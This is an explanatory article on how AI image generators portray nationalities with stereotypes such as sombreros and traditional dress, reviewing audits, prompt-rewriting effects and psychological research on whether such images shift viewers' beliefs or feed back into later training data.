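# Can AI-generated images that stereotype nationalities change what people believe, and do the changes feed back into later images?

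## What does it mean to say that AI images change attitudes to a nationality?

A text-to-image generator, such as Midjourney or Stable Diffusion, is a computer model that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. A prompt such as "a Mexican person" doesn't specify details like age, clothes, expression or surroundings, so the generator fills them in, and for many countries it uses the same few stereotypical details. In 2023, Victoria Turk of Rest of World, a news site that covers technology outside the West, reported that 99 of 100 Midjourney pictures for that prompt included a sombrero or a similar hat.

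Suppose a sales trainer in Oslo puts one of those pictures on a slide about Mexican customers. Forty colleagues see it, none of whom wrote the prompt or saw the other 99 pictures. An advert or a social media post would show the same hat to many more people who have never used an image generator. The worry is that such pictures encourage national stereotypes, meaning generalised beliefs about what the people of a country look like, do or are like. People with those beliefs may then publish more such pictures, which become training material for the next generators.

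### How the hat gets into the picture

Image generators learn from pictures paired with captions. Stable Diffusion's training data came from LAION-5B, a collection of almost six billion image-text pairs from across the web. Most generators rely on diffusion. As The Conversation outlines, software adds random noise to a picture during training, and the model learns to remove the noise, using the caption as a guide. After training, the model can start from pure noise and remove it until a picture that fits a new prompt appears. That picture tends to resemble the images that most often accompanied similar words in the training data. If web pages mostly put the word "Mexican" beside festival costumes, and seldom beside an accountant in Monterrey, a prompt for "a Mexican person" will probably produce someone in a festival costume.

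The captions can carry stereotypes too. Hoda Heidari of Carnegie Mellon University told Rest of World that people who label pictures by country of origin bring in their own stereotypes, and may more easily write "Nigerian" under a Black man in traditional dress.

Stereotypes like the sombrero of 2023 also appear in newer systems. Some of these add a step called prompt revision, in which a language model rewrites the user's prompt before the image model receives it. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) compared pictures that two image models generated from original and rewritten prompts. In each model, 13 to 15 markers became significantly more common after the rewriting, and only one or two became rarer. Pictures of Finland showed snow, pine and birch even when the prompt was about politics or advertising.

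### Four things that can change in a viewer

People mean different things when they say that images "change attitudes". In Rest of World's article, Doyin Atewologun, who runs a leadership consultancy, talks about how people come to believe something is true. Heidari talks about access to jobs, health care and financial services. Either claim could be true while the other is false.

A frequency estimate is a person's guess at what share of a group has some feature. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) showed US participants six generated pictures of Middle Eastern men and then asked what percentage of Middle Eastern men have beards. People who had seen six bearded men gave higher figures than people who had seen no pictures, and people who had seen men with varying amounts of facial hair gave lower ones. Participants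 had to describe each man's facial hair before giving their estimate, so they may have paid more attention to the beards than they would to pictures on a slide in a meeting. The researchers did not ask whether participants came to like Middle Eastern men less.

An attitude is how favourably a person regards a group, and it can stay the same while beliefs about the group change. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), people from several countries judged generated pictures of their own culture. Swiss raters found stereotypes in every picture but called none demeaning, while Ugandan raters called 60% of theirs demeaning. The study did not measure how the pictures affected outsiders, but a viewer might come away overestimating how often the Swiss eat fondue and still like them as much as before. Conversely, a trade dispute can make someone like a country less without changing their beliefs about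 what its people wear.

Psychologists also look for associations that people do not report, or do not want to. An implicit association is a link between a group and a trait that researchers infer from response times, usually with the Implicit Association Test (IAT). *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard procedure. Words or pictures appear on a screen one at a time, and the person sorts each with a left or right key. A test about nationality might use Mexican and Canadian names and words for rural and urban life. In one task, Mexican names and rural words share the left key, while Canadian names and urban words share the right. In the other, the two sets of names swap keys. Someone who sorts faster when Mexican names and rural words share a key presumably associates the two more strongly. The score,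 D, is the difference in average response time between the two tasks, divided by the standard deviation of that person's response times.

The same procedure measures attitude indirectly when it uses pleasant and unpleasant words in place of country and city. Greenwald and colleagues advise researchers to keep pleasantness out of a test of stereotypes, because otherwise the score mixes belief with liking.

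The IAT is noisy. When the same people take it twice, their scores correlate at about .50 on average. Greenwald and colleagues consider that good enough for comparing the averages of two experimental groups, but not for diagnosing one person. First-time scores also tend to be more extreme than later ones, so in a before-and-after study without a control group, the effect of practice can look like a change in attitude. Santos, Do Bú and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit association tests for all*, add that people can fake results when instructed to and that skill at switching between tasks affects the score. They still defend the test, arguing that it predicts some behaviour between groups better than self-reports alone. The editorial *Twenty Years After Implicit Association Test* calls that gain negligible.

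Implicit scores can change without a change in stated views. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which the mere presence of a Black experimenter changed participants' implicit scores but not their stated views.

A change in attitude could also mean a change in decisions, such as whom to invite for an interview. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) had 570 US adults judge job applicants in a simulation. Some participants saw profiles with AI-generated faces that earlier raters had found very attractive, and others saw ordinary photographs. The profiles gave no names or places. Everyone also judged the same twelve real candidates. Participants who had seen the AI faces advanced those candidates to an interview 72.5% of the time, against 77.4% for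 those who had seen ordinary photographs. Contrast could explain the gap, because an average face looks worse after a run of very attractive ones. The experiment cannot confirm this, since the AI faces also differed from the real ones in polish and demographic make-up, and the result was only just statistically significant (P = 0.037). But if contrast is the explanation, seeing generated pictures could lead a recruiter to turn down a Mexican applicant without teaching the recruiter anything false about Mexicans.

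### How large is a change?

Experiments report these changes in percentage points, in ratings from 1 to 7, or in response times. To compare them, researchers use an effect size, most often Cohen's d:

$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{s}$$

$M_1$ and $M_2$ are the averages of two groups, and $s$ is their pooled standard deviation. If guesses about beards have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and viewers of bearded men guess 10 points higher on average than non-viewers, d is 0.5. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* recommends expressing d as a probability, which is more intuitive. If the distributions are bell-shaped and d is 0.5, a random viewer guesses higher than a random non-viewer about 64% of the time. At d = 0.2 the figure is 56%, and with no effect it is 50%.

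Jacob Cohen, who proposed the measure, called 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, and admitted that the cut-offs were arbitrary. Effects in social psychology tend to be smaller. *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions* gives 0.15, 0.36 and 0.65 as that field's small, medium and large. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* points out that a small effect that recurs often may matter more in total than a large, rare one. That would apply to pictures people see every day if the effects add up rather than fade between one picture and the next.

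Work on implicit measures suggests that changing one outcome does not change the others much. Forscher and colleagues pooled 492 studies, with 87,418 participants, of procedures for changing implicit scores. The changes in those scores were often smaller than d = 0.30. Stated views changed less, behaviour hardly changed, and the shifts in implicit scores did not account for the shifts in either. Few of these studies resemble showing someone a stereotyped image on a slide, such as a sombrero, but most used brief, single-session procedures, which are roughly comparable to the exposure a slide gives.

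There are hints that stated attitudes can change without a change in implicit ones. The systematic review *Counter‐narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation* covers messages meant to counter extremist ones. In two samples, stated hostility towards an out-group fell by 0.25 standard deviations after the messages, while two studies with implicit measures found no significant change. However, the stated and implicit measures were taken by different people, and these studies had no control group.

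Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, did better by taking both measures from the same people. Their 423 US participants searched Google for images of occupations, for news text about occupations, or, as a control, for unrelated things such as apples. The image group then reported stronger links between occupations and one gender than the other two groups. On an IAT that paired men with science and women with the liberal arts, the image group scored higher than the control group. It also scored higher than the text group, but that difference was not statistically significant. The researchers call the implicit result suggestive and base their conclusion on what participants reported.

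### Nationality, race, ethnicity and region

Most experiments on images and stereotypes concern gender, race or a region, whereas a nationality is membership of a state, whatever a person's looks or descent. Nigerians, for example, belong to more than 300 ethnic groups and speak more than 500 languages, and about half of them are Muslim. "Middle Eastern", the label in the beard experiment, covers Turks, Iranians, Lebanese and many other nationalities. AlDahoul and colleagues treat it as one of six races, along with "Indian", which is usually a nationality.

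National labels also produce different pictures from racial or ethnic ones. Alvero and colleagues collected faces from 27 generators for 14 racial, ethnic and national labels, and used automated measures to score their attractiveness. "Nigerian" faces scored lower than "Black" ones, "Mexican" lower than "Hispanic/Latino", and "Indian" lower than "South Asian". Participants who see generated "Black" faces in an experiment are therefore not seeing what a prompt for "a Nigerian" would have produced.

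Gender research has another advantage that research on nationality mostly lacks. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the share of women in each occupation, so researchers can tell whether a picture or a belief exaggerates the real share. Nobody publishes the share of Mexicans who wear a sombrero on a typical day. It is plainly nowhere near 99%, but for subtler markers an experimenter may be able to show that a belief changed without being able to show that it became less accurate.

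### From stereotyped pictures to a feedback loop

The most modest claim is that generators reproduce stereotypes, which anyone can check by looking at the images. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) checked it with Stable Diffusion in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*. Their prompt for an Ethiopian man and his car produced an image of poverty, while the same prompt with "American" did not. They also warn of discrimination and hostility, but they base this warning on older psychological research on stereotypical images and did not test any viewers themselves.

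The claim that the images change viewers, in any of the four ways, is stronger. Supporting it requires an experiment with human participants, random assignment and a comparison group. The feedback-loop hypothesis is stronger still. It holds that the changes in viewers affect later images, and that the stereotype grows with each cycle.

The word "amplify" tends to obscure the differences between these claims. Bianchi and colleagues use "stereotype amplification" to mean a gap between generated images and reality. They found that 99% of the software developers in the generated images were white, compared with 56% of real software developers in the United States. This exaggeration occurs in a single step and could stay the same size indefinitely.

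A complete loop has four links:

1. Beliefs to training pictures. People photograph, caption and publish partly according to what they already think a nationality looks like.
2. Training pictures to output. A model can copy the skew in its training material, soften it or exaggerate it. AlDahoul and colleagues found equal numbers of men and women in a sample of Stable Diffusion's training faces, but 65% men in its output for "a photo of a person".
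3. Output to viewers. People see the generated pictures, and an estimate, an attitude, an implicit association or a decision changes.
4. Viewers to new pictures. The changed viewers write different prompts or choose and post different pictures, and some of those end up in the next training set.

Evidence for one step in the feedback loop does not establish the whole loop. If viewers change their minds but post the same pictures as before, their new attitudes do not affect later images. Even a complete loop strengthens a stereotype only if bias increases with each cycle. Generated pictures can also enter training data without changing anyone's mind, so later images might become more stereotyped while viewers' attitudes stay the same.

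Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, tested more than one link in such a loop, for gender and Google image search. Across 37 countries, and then across 52, greater gender inequality correlated with a larger share of men in the image results for "person". They then showed 130 Americans image results for unfamiliar trades such as peruker (a wig-maker). Some sets were 90% male, to match the results in the more unequal countries, and others were half male. After seeing the balanced sets, participants were more likely to picture a woman in the trade and to hire one. The mostly male sets left participants' expectations about the same, already biased towards men, and increased that bias only in a follow-up experiment. A loop can strengthen a stereotype only if the images do more than maintain it. Vlasceanu and Amodio write that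 their results suggest a cycle of bias between society, AI and users, but they did not test whether users' choices affect later images. Their participants chose job candidates, and those choices did not change what Google showed other people.

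## How do image generators portray nationalities, and do they exaggerate?

Generated pictures can strengthen a stereotype only if they are more stereotyped than the country itself, the photographs the model learned from, or the beliefs viewers already hold. Researchers who audit image generators often leave out that comparison. They give a model fixed prompts, generate hundreds or thousands of pictures, and count what appears. The counts now cover almost every country, and the same few markers keep appearing. It is harder to say whether the pictures exaggerate, because that depends on what they are compared with.

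### From a hundred hats to 135 nationalities

The first audits were small. In 2022, Bianchi and colleagues examined AI-generated images of men of different nationalities with their cars and houses, and a year later Rest of World counted the hats in Midjourney images. Both chose only a few countries, so it is unclear how typical those cases were.

*ViSAGe* (Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2024) started instead from SeeGULL, a list of known stereotypes. It holds close to 7,000 pairs of a nationality and an attribute, such as "Mexicans, sombrero" or "Germans, practical". Some attributes, like "practical", are hard to show in a picture, so three annotators judged which of the 1,994 attributes could be shown, and the researchers kept the 385 on which all three agreed. They then generated 15 pictures for each of 135 nationalities with Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. In other rounds, annotators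 saw each picture with the stereotypes listed for its nationality, mixed with an equal number of random visual attributes, and ticked the ones they saw in the picture. They did not know which nationality the prompt had named.

For each nationality, the researchers divided the average rate at which annotators ticked stereotypes by the rate for random attributes:

$$\theta = \frac{L(\text{stereotype})}{L(\text{random})}$$

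A θ of 1 would mean that the listed stereotypes appear no more often than random attributes. On average θ was about 3, and for Nigerians it was 27. For Swedes, Danes, Togolese and Zimbabweans, annotators ticked no random attributes, so θ is infinite. These infinite values probably have more to do with the small sample of 15 pictures per country than with anything particular to those nationalities.

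The random attributes are a useful control, since annotators looking for something "colourful" may find it in any picture. But the threefold figure includes plain description as well as caricature. "Dark" is on the list for the Sudanese, so a picture of a dark-skinned Sudanese man counts as stereotypical, as does a picture of a starving one.

Jha and colleagues also tested whether a user can steer the model away from a stereotype. They compared pictures using CLIP, a model that converts images into lists of numbers so that similar images get similar numbers. For 121 of the 135 nationalities, the pictures from a neutral prompt were closer to those from a stereotyped prompt than to those from a non-stereotyped one. "A Bangladeshi person", "a poor Bangladeshi person" and "a rich Bangladeshi person" produced much the same pictures. For the Swiss, adding "rich" or "poor" made a clear difference.

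### Traditional dress in everyday scenes

It is perhaps not surprising that nationality dominates the picture when the prompt is as bare as "a Mexican person". Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, used more detailed prompts, which described people from a named country cooking at home, drinking coffee in a coffee shop, jogging, playing soccer in a park, or working on a laptop. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview each generated one picture per activity for each of 206 nationalities, 2,060 pictures in all.

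People wore traditional dress in 28.4% of the images, but the share varied widely by region and was 70.4% for the Middle East and North Africa and 65.0% for South Asia. When Gemini drew couples cooking, 19 of the 21 Middle Eastern and North African pictures showed traditional dress. It was also more common for poorer countries, at 53.3% for the World Bank's low-income group. Traditional dress was more strongly associated with region than with income, with a Cramér's V (a measure of association from 0 to 1) of 0.43 for region and 0.28 for income.

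As with sombreros, there are no statistics to show whether 70% is too high, and in some Gulf states many men ordinarily wear traditional dress every day. Alsudais therefore added a second label that doesn't require population statistics, marking clothing in the jogging and soccer pictures as impractical if nobody could sensibly exercise in it. The label applied to 15.9% of the pictures. This is much stronger evidence of distortion, because people who wear a robe to the office don't usually run in one. But the label also covered suits and other formal wear, so some of these pictures may be odd rather than stereotyped.

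Gemini, the newer model, showed people in traditional dress a little less often than DALL-E 3 did, in 25.7% of its pictures compared with 31.1%. It showed athletes in impractical clothes slightly more often, in 75 pictures compared with 56, but that difference could be due to chance.

The audit sometimes applied the label "traditional" broadly. A soccer picture counted if a single spectator wore traditional clothes, and clothes from a neighbouring country counted too. With one picture per model and activity, the audit allows comparisons between regions but provides little evidence about any one country.

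Automatic graders, the models developers often use to score how well a picture matches its prompt, also give higher scores to pictures with traditional dress. Alsudais tested three, and all did so on average, although no prompt had asked for such clothes. The effect sizes were 0.24 for CLIP, 0.33 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.61 for ALIGN. When Alsudais removed the country from the text and scored the same pictures again, ALIGN and GPT-4.1 mini gave slightly higher scores to the pictures without traditional dress. So these two graders seem to treat such clothes as part of what a country's name means. A developer who used these scores to choose between two versions of a generator could end up choosing the more stereotyped one.

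### What the rewriting step adds

DALL-E 3 rewrites users' prompts, and OpenAI's API returns the rewritten text, so Alsudais could check how often it contained the word "traditional".

| Activity | Pictures with traditional dress (both models) | DALL-E 3's rewritten prompts with "traditional" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 44.7% | 88.5% |
| Coffee shop | 42.5% | 31.5% |
| Soccer | 23.3% | 4.3% |
| Jogging | 19.4% | 10.1% |
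| Laptop work | 12.1% | 1.0% |

The word "traditional" is most common in the rewritten prompts for the two activities with the most traditional dress, which suggests that the rewriting is part of the cause. In the cooking prompts, though, the word may describe the food. The rewritten prompt for a Saudi couple mentions both traditional attire and a traditional dish. The word also can't explain every case, because about half of DALL-E 3's pictures with traditional dress came from rewritten prompts that did not contain it. Either other words in those prompts called for such clothes, or the image model added them.

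*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* examines this step in more detail. The researchers wrote 280 prompts for everyday things such as "a living room" or "a family". They made versions of each both without a place and with one, in the local language, and using 31 pairings of a language and a place brought the total to 8,960 prompts. They sent these to DALL-E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5, the last two in March and April 2026, and collected the rewritten prompts.

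The first measurement was how far naming a place moves the rewritten prompt from the version with no place in it. The United States moved it least in all three systems, followed by the United Kingdom. In effect, a living room with no country attached is already close to an American one. Finland and several Middle Eastern and North African places moved it most. Whether a large shift is a fault depends on what the rewriter adds, since a living room in Cairo should differ from one in Ohio.

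To answer that, the researchers built a flattening score, which is meant to be high when a few typical words turn up whatever the topic:

$$\text{flattening} = \frac{\text{prevalence} + \text{spread}}{2}$$

Both parts of the score rely on distinctive words, which the rewriter inserts often for one place and seldom for others. Prevalence is the share of the inserted vocabulary that is distinctive. Spread is the share of prompts that received at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words. For the Swiss and Nordic pairings, prevalence was only 15–22%, but spread was 77–96%. A prevalence of 0.18 and a spread of 0.90 would give a score of 0.54.

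Those pairings were the most flattened. Prompts for Switzerland included "alps", "chalet" and "fondue" on nearly every subject. Prompts for Saudi Arabia included "desert" and "thobe", a long robe, and those for Egypt included "pyramid" and "sphinx". When the researchers asked DALL-E 3 for an opposition politician in Australia, the rewritten prompt placed a koala in the foreground. Mexico's list includes the sombrero, three years after Rest of World's count.

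This ranking looks quite different from Alsudais's, where the Middle East and South Asia came out worst. The two audits measured different things. A picture of a Swiss office with the Alps in every window is flattened even if nobody in it wears traditional dress. The score also favours the Swiss result because it is a simple average, so a very high spread can make up for a low prevalence, although the researchers write that flattening requires both to be high.

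The rewriting may not change the pictures, because the image model might add the Alps anyway. To test this, the researchers compared pictures made from original and rewritten prompts. They used two image models that have no rewriting step of their own, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev, and kept everything except the prompt constant. A third model described the pictures, and the researchers counted the words in its descriptions. The prompts were in English and were about the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India.

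Rewriting the prompts made 13 to 15 markers more common and raised the pictures' average flattening score from 0.75 to 0.86 for SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 for Flux. Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of Australia only after the rewriting, as did pubs and cobblestones for the United Kingdom. India was a partial exception because both image models already drew bindis (forehead marks) and dhotis (wrapped garments) from the original prompts, though the rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

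The experiment shows that rewriting prompts can put stereotypes into pictures that would otherwise lack them. It is weaker evidence of how much of the stereotyping in commercial products comes from rewriting, because the rewriter was a small language model, gpt-5.4-nano, and neither image model is part of the systems that OpenAI and Google sell. In those systems, on average, between 33% and 46% of the most distinctive things in the pictures were already among the most distinctive words in the rewritten prompts. The rest may come from the image model.

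An extra test on Switzerland separated the effect of rewriting a prompt from the effect of translating it. The researchers compared pictures from German, French and Italian prompts with those from English prompts ending in "in Switzerland", and then with those from rewritten English prompts. Changing the language added fairly random things, such as billboards and stovetops, while rewriting added lederhosen and fondue.

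Some prompts are blocked before they reach the image model. DALL-E 3 refused 72% of the politics prompts about China and 50% of the Russian-language ones about Russia, but fewer than 17% of those about English-speaking countries. Imagen 4 refused none. Alsudais had to leave out South Sudan because OpenAI's interface flagged every prompt that named it, and later had to leave out Sudan and Myanmar as well. Pictures of countries with recent wars also seemed to show a generic look for the region, which Alsudais suspects is a side effect of safety filters. If so, filters meant to block offensive pictures may also make a country's people look more alike.

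### The language of the prompt

A picture can also reflect a nationality other than the one named in the prompt. If a user asks in Finnish for a photo of a German person, the picture should look the same as if the user had asked in English. Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026), in *SoS*, tested whether the prompt's language affects the picture, using 171 national and cultural identities, 14 languages and seven image models, most of them openly available and released from 2022 to 2024. Native speakers translated the prompts.

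Their score compares each picture with two averages:

$$\text{SoS} = \cos(\text{identity}, \text{picture}) - \cos(\text{language}, \text{picture})$$

Here, cos is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. For the user in Helsinki, "identity" is the average embedding of the pictures of Germans, and "language" is the average embedding of the pictures from Finnish prompts. The score is positive if the picture is more like other pictures of Germans, and negative if it is more like other pictures from Finnish prompts, whatever nationality those prompts named.

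Six of the seven models had negative average scores, ranging from −0.007 for Kandinsky 3 to −0.048 for Stable Diffusion XL. Only AltDiffusion, which its developers trained on several languages, had a positive average. Finnish prompts often produced snowy forests, and more than 68% of one Stable Diffusion model's pictures from these prompts contained trees. Given Amharic prompts, Stable Diffusion 3 produced arid, sandy scenes in over a fifth of cases.

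Holtermann and colleagues also generated pictures from successive layers of the text encoder, the part of the model that processes the prompt, in two models. The prompt's language had a stronger effect on pictures from later layers. By their explanation, an encoder with little training in Finnish detects that the text is Finnish but captures little of its meaning, so the model draws what it associates with Finnish.

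The paper reports "strong" language effects in at least two languages for every model but AltDiffusion. It defines "strong" as the lowest-scoring quarter of all combinations of model and language, so some effects would count as strong even if all of them were small. The score agreed with the majority of three human judges 74% of the time, so it does track something people can see. But the finding may not apply to every commercial system. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* reports that DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 turned all prompts into English when rewriting them, so their image models received no Finnish text.

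### Sameness within a country

Many of these results concern how alike the people look as much as any single marker. A generator homogenises a group when it shows the members as more alike than they are, and it can do this even when each detail is accurate. Many Middle Eastern men have beards, for example, but when AlDahoul and colleagues measured the similarity of images from Stable Diffusion XL, they found that nearly all the Middle Eastern men were bearded and brown-skinned and wore traditional clothes.

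Image generators stereotype rich countries too. *AI's Blind Spots* (2025) tested FLUX 1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 on American places and found that a prompt for the "United States" tends to produce a big city, which leaves out the rural states. Within Europe, the stereotypes follow an old division between east and west. *Synthetic Fast Food?* (Kalpokas, Oksymets and Šalaševičiūtė, 2026) audited generated pictures and texts about selected European states. These mostly portrayed Central and Eastern European countries as rural, traditional and backward-looking. They portrayed Western Europe as urban, but romanticized and set in the past.

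The word lists from the prompt-revision audit partly fit this pattern. Romania's list includes "rural", "folk" and "orthodox", but France's includes "baguette", "beret" and "vineyard", which are not especially modern or urban either. Romania also had one of the lowest flattening scores. The rewriter used most of its Romanian words only for topics where they made sense, so a country can get old-fashioned imagery in some topics without getting it in all of them.

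Naming a nationality in a prompt can also undo a correction that developers have made for the general case. Dehdashtian, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) generated pictures of doctors for *OASIS Uncovers*. Men made up 93% of the doctors from Stable Diffusion 2 and 78% of those from Stable Diffusion 3, perhaps because the developers had balanced the newer model's training data after public criticism. Stable Diffusion 3's share of men rose to 98% when the prompt asked for an Indian doctor and 100% when it asked for an Iranian one. Any balancing of doctors in general did not carry over to Iranian doctors, and nobody can collect balanced photographs for every pairing of a job and a country.

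### Exaggerated compared with the real country?

The most obvious yardstick for exaggeration is the population itself. Dehdashtian and colleagues built their stereotype score on it:

$$\Psi = \max(0,\; P - P^*)$$

The score is P, the share of generated pictures that show an attribute, minus P*, the share of real people who have it. If 34% of Iranians have beards and 84% of the generated ones do, the score is 50 percentage points. If P is below P*, the score is zero. The researchers chose to compare against the real share because earlier measures treated any departure from an even split as bias. Under those measures, a model would have to show half of all Iranians in turbans to count as fair.

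They generated 2,000 pictures per nationality with each of three models. Some of the results, in percent, were:

| Nationality and attribute | Real share, as the researchers set it | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian, turban | 0.2 | 27.3 | 69.0 | 38.2 |
| Iranian, beard | 34 | 96.6 | 99.7 | 83.5 |
| Indian, turban | 2 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Mexican, moustache | 25 | 77.8 | 34.1 | 84.7 |
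| Mexican, sombrero | 50 | 56.6 | 17.6 | 58.6 |

Image generators greatly exaggerate how many Iranians wear turbans, by more than any plausible error in the real figure could explain, but they don't exaggerate how many Indians do. Newer models are not reliably better. Stable Diffusion 3 drew far fewer Mexicans with moustaches than Stable Diffusion 2 did, but more than twice as many Iranians with turbans.

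The last row is suspect because it assumes that half of all Mexicans wear sombreros. Where the researchers found no statistics, they treated the attribute as a matter of choice and set P*, the real share, at 50%. FLUX.1 therefore scores only 8.6 points for sombreros, when the true excess must be close to 58. Stable Diffusion 3 gets a perfect zero, even though more than one in six of its pictures shows a sombrero. The moustache figure rests on a similar guess, that half of Mexican men have one. The score depends on an accurate P*, but P* is often a guess for clothing, the most common marker of nationality in these audits.

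The score also depends on which word in a pair, such as "man" and "woman", is listed as the stereotype. Only 31.6% of the Indians in FLUX.1's images were men, against 51% in reality. This scores zero because the list has "man" as the stereotype, but the same images would score about 19 points if it had "woman" instead.

The counts come from CLIP, which adds some error. On a standard set of celebrity photographs, it recognised gender correctly 99% of the time but beards only 83% of the time. That error could shift a beard figure by several points, but it couldn't explain the difference between 34% and 99.7%.

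A model that drew the same bearded man and the same clean-shaven man over and over, in their real proportions, would homogenise a nationality even though every Ψ was zero. Dehdashtian and colleagues therefore added a measure of how much the pictures vary along each attribute. Stable Diffusion 3's pictures tended to vary little for all three nationalities, even where its stereotype scores had improved.

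They also report that countries with more internet users have lower stereotype scores, and suggest that countries with little presence online get cruder portraits. This is plausible, but the comparison covers only India, Mexico and Iran, and many other differences between those countries could explain the pattern.

### Exaggerated compared with the training data?

A model that draws too many turbans may be copying training photographs that show too many. To find out whether the model adds to the excess, researchers have to compare its output with its training data. AlDahoul and colleagues did this for race and gender by running the same classifier on 10,000 Stable Diffusion XL pictures of "a person" and 88,714 training images from LAION-5B.

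The study found that the share of men rose from about half of the training sample to 65% of the output, while the share of white people fell from 63% to 47%. The model therefore reduced the overrepresentation of white people but introduced an overrepresentation of men. The claim that generators "amplify the bias in their data" doesn't hold here unless it specifies which bias. Some groups still rarely appeared. Only 3% of the generated people were Asian, a category that covers many nationalities, from Chinese to Indonesian.

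Differences between captions and prompts also make it harder to compare generated pictures with training data. Dehdashtian and colleagues cite *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, by Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, among the studies showing that prompts play a significant part in the bias of generated pictures. People write captions for pictures that already exist, mentioning what is notable and leaving out what seems obvious or irrelevant, while an auditor's prompt usually gives little detail.

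In an invented example, a training set has 1,000 pictures of Mexicans, and 100 of them show a sombrero. The captions use the word "Mexican" for 80 of those 100, because the hat is the point of the picture, but for only 20 of the other 900, which have captions like "Our accounts team" or "Ana at the beach". So a sombrero appears in 10% of all the pictures of Mexicans, but in 80% of those whose captions say "Mexican". If a model trained on this set draws sombreros in 85% of its pictures of "a Mexican person", it amplifies the stereotype by 75 percentage points relative to all the pictures, but by only five relative to those whose captions say "Mexican".

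Both comparisons are legitimate. The narrow one shows what the model does with the associations it was given, while the broad one shows how the whole process, including captioning, distorts the pictures people took. AlDahoul and colleagues made a broad comparison, since they did not match their sample to captions that resemble "a photo of a person". Some of the apparent shift towards men could therefore come from captions. For example, if captions mention gender more often for women than for men, pictures captioned only "person" might include a larger share of men than the full sample does. The comparison also covers only race and gender, so it doesn't show whether a model includes sombreros in pictures of Mexicans more often than its training pictures do.

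Some evidence suggests how a model could exaggerate. Diffusion models build a picture in steps, and Dehdashtian and colleagues worked out what the final picture would be if the model continued in the direction of its first step. For "an Iranian person", FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 tended to start from someone with a turban and a beard, even when the finished picture had neither. The first step points roughly towards the average of what the model has learned for that prompt, and later steps add variation. If they added too little, the picture would stay near the average, and a marker that is common in the training data could become almost universal in the output. This is only a possible mechanism, and the researchers did not compare the results with the training pictures.

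### Exaggerated compared with what people believe?

The most important comparison for viewers may be between the images and their own beliefs, but none of these audits compared its images with a survey of what people think about the nationalities shown. Jha and colleagues come closest in *ViSAGe*, which checks images against SeeGULL, a list of stereotypes. However, SeeGULL's compilers used generative models to build it, and *ViSAGe* uses it only to check whether an attribute is a known stereotype. This can confirm that sombreros are a stereotype of Mexicans, but not whether the images show them more often than people expect.

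SeeGULL also covers nationalities unevenly, with 63 visual attributes for Australians and one each for the Swiss, Canadians and Ukrainians. When Holtermann and colleagues checked their pictures against it, FLUX.1's pictures from Chinese prompts covered 61.9% of the visual stereotypes listed for the Chinese. Its pictures from Finnish prompts showed many snowy forests but covered 0%, because the only visual stereotype listed for Finns is the sauna.

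For a better comparison, researchers would ask people what percentage of Iranians wear a turban, then measure the percentage who wear one in the pictures those people are likely to see. Suppose the average guess is 40%. All three models in the OASIS audit draw Iranians in turbans far more often than Iranians wear them, but Stable Diffusion 2, at 27%, would show fewer than these viewers expect. FLUX.1, at 38%, would roughly match their guess, and Stable Diffusion 3, at 69%, would far exceed it. If people move their guesses towards what they see, the same inaccurate set of images could raise one viewer's estimate and lower another's.

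## How could seeing such images change a viewer's beliefs?

Whether people move their guesses towards what they see depends on how they learn from pictures. Psychologists and communication researchers have proposed several mechanisms, mostly with news, adverts and written claims in mind. More than one may operate when forty colleagues look at a slide of a man in a sombrero, but they lead to different expectations about whose beliefs change, how long the change lasts and whether an "AI-generated" label would prevent it.

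### Counting examples

Someone guessing how many Iranians have beards will probably think of Iranians they have met or seen, and base the guess on how many of them had beards. AI-generated images can add to the examples they recall.

Suppose a viewer believes that 60% of a group has some feature, based on ten remembered people, six of whom had it. The viewer then sees six AI-generated pictures of the group, all showing the feature. If each picture counts as much as a real person, the estimate rises to 12 of 16, or 75%. A viewer who distrusts AI images might count each one as only a fifth of a person. The six pictures then add 1.2 cases, and the estimate rises to 7.2 of 11.2, or about 64%.

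In general, suppose the old estimate p rests on n remembered cases. The viewer sees m pictures, a share q of which show the feature, and gives each picture the weight w:

$$\text{new estimate} = \frac{np + wmq}{n + wm}$$

The same six pictures have very different effects depending on n:

| Remembered cases behind the 60% | New estimate, full weight | New estimate, one-fifth weight |
|---|---|---|
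| 2 | 90% | 75% |
| 10 | 75% | 64% |
| 100 | 62% | 60% |

Most people in an Oslo office have met hundreds of Swedes but few Mexicans, and perhaps no Paraguayans. Six pictures of Paraguayans should therefore shift their estimates much more than six pictures of Swedes. The formula predicts that beliefs about little-known nationalities are easier to shift than beliefs about familiar ones, but it can't be used to calculate the size of the shift because nobody can observe n directly.

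A viewer would be wrong to give each AI-generated picture as much weight as a real person, even if every picture looked like a photograph. Six pictures of Iranians from FLUX.1 mostly repeat what the model associates with the word "Iranian", so they are not six separate pieces of evidence about Iran, as six real Iranians would be. If each picture gets one-fifth the weight of a real person, the six together count for slightly more than one person, which may still be too much.

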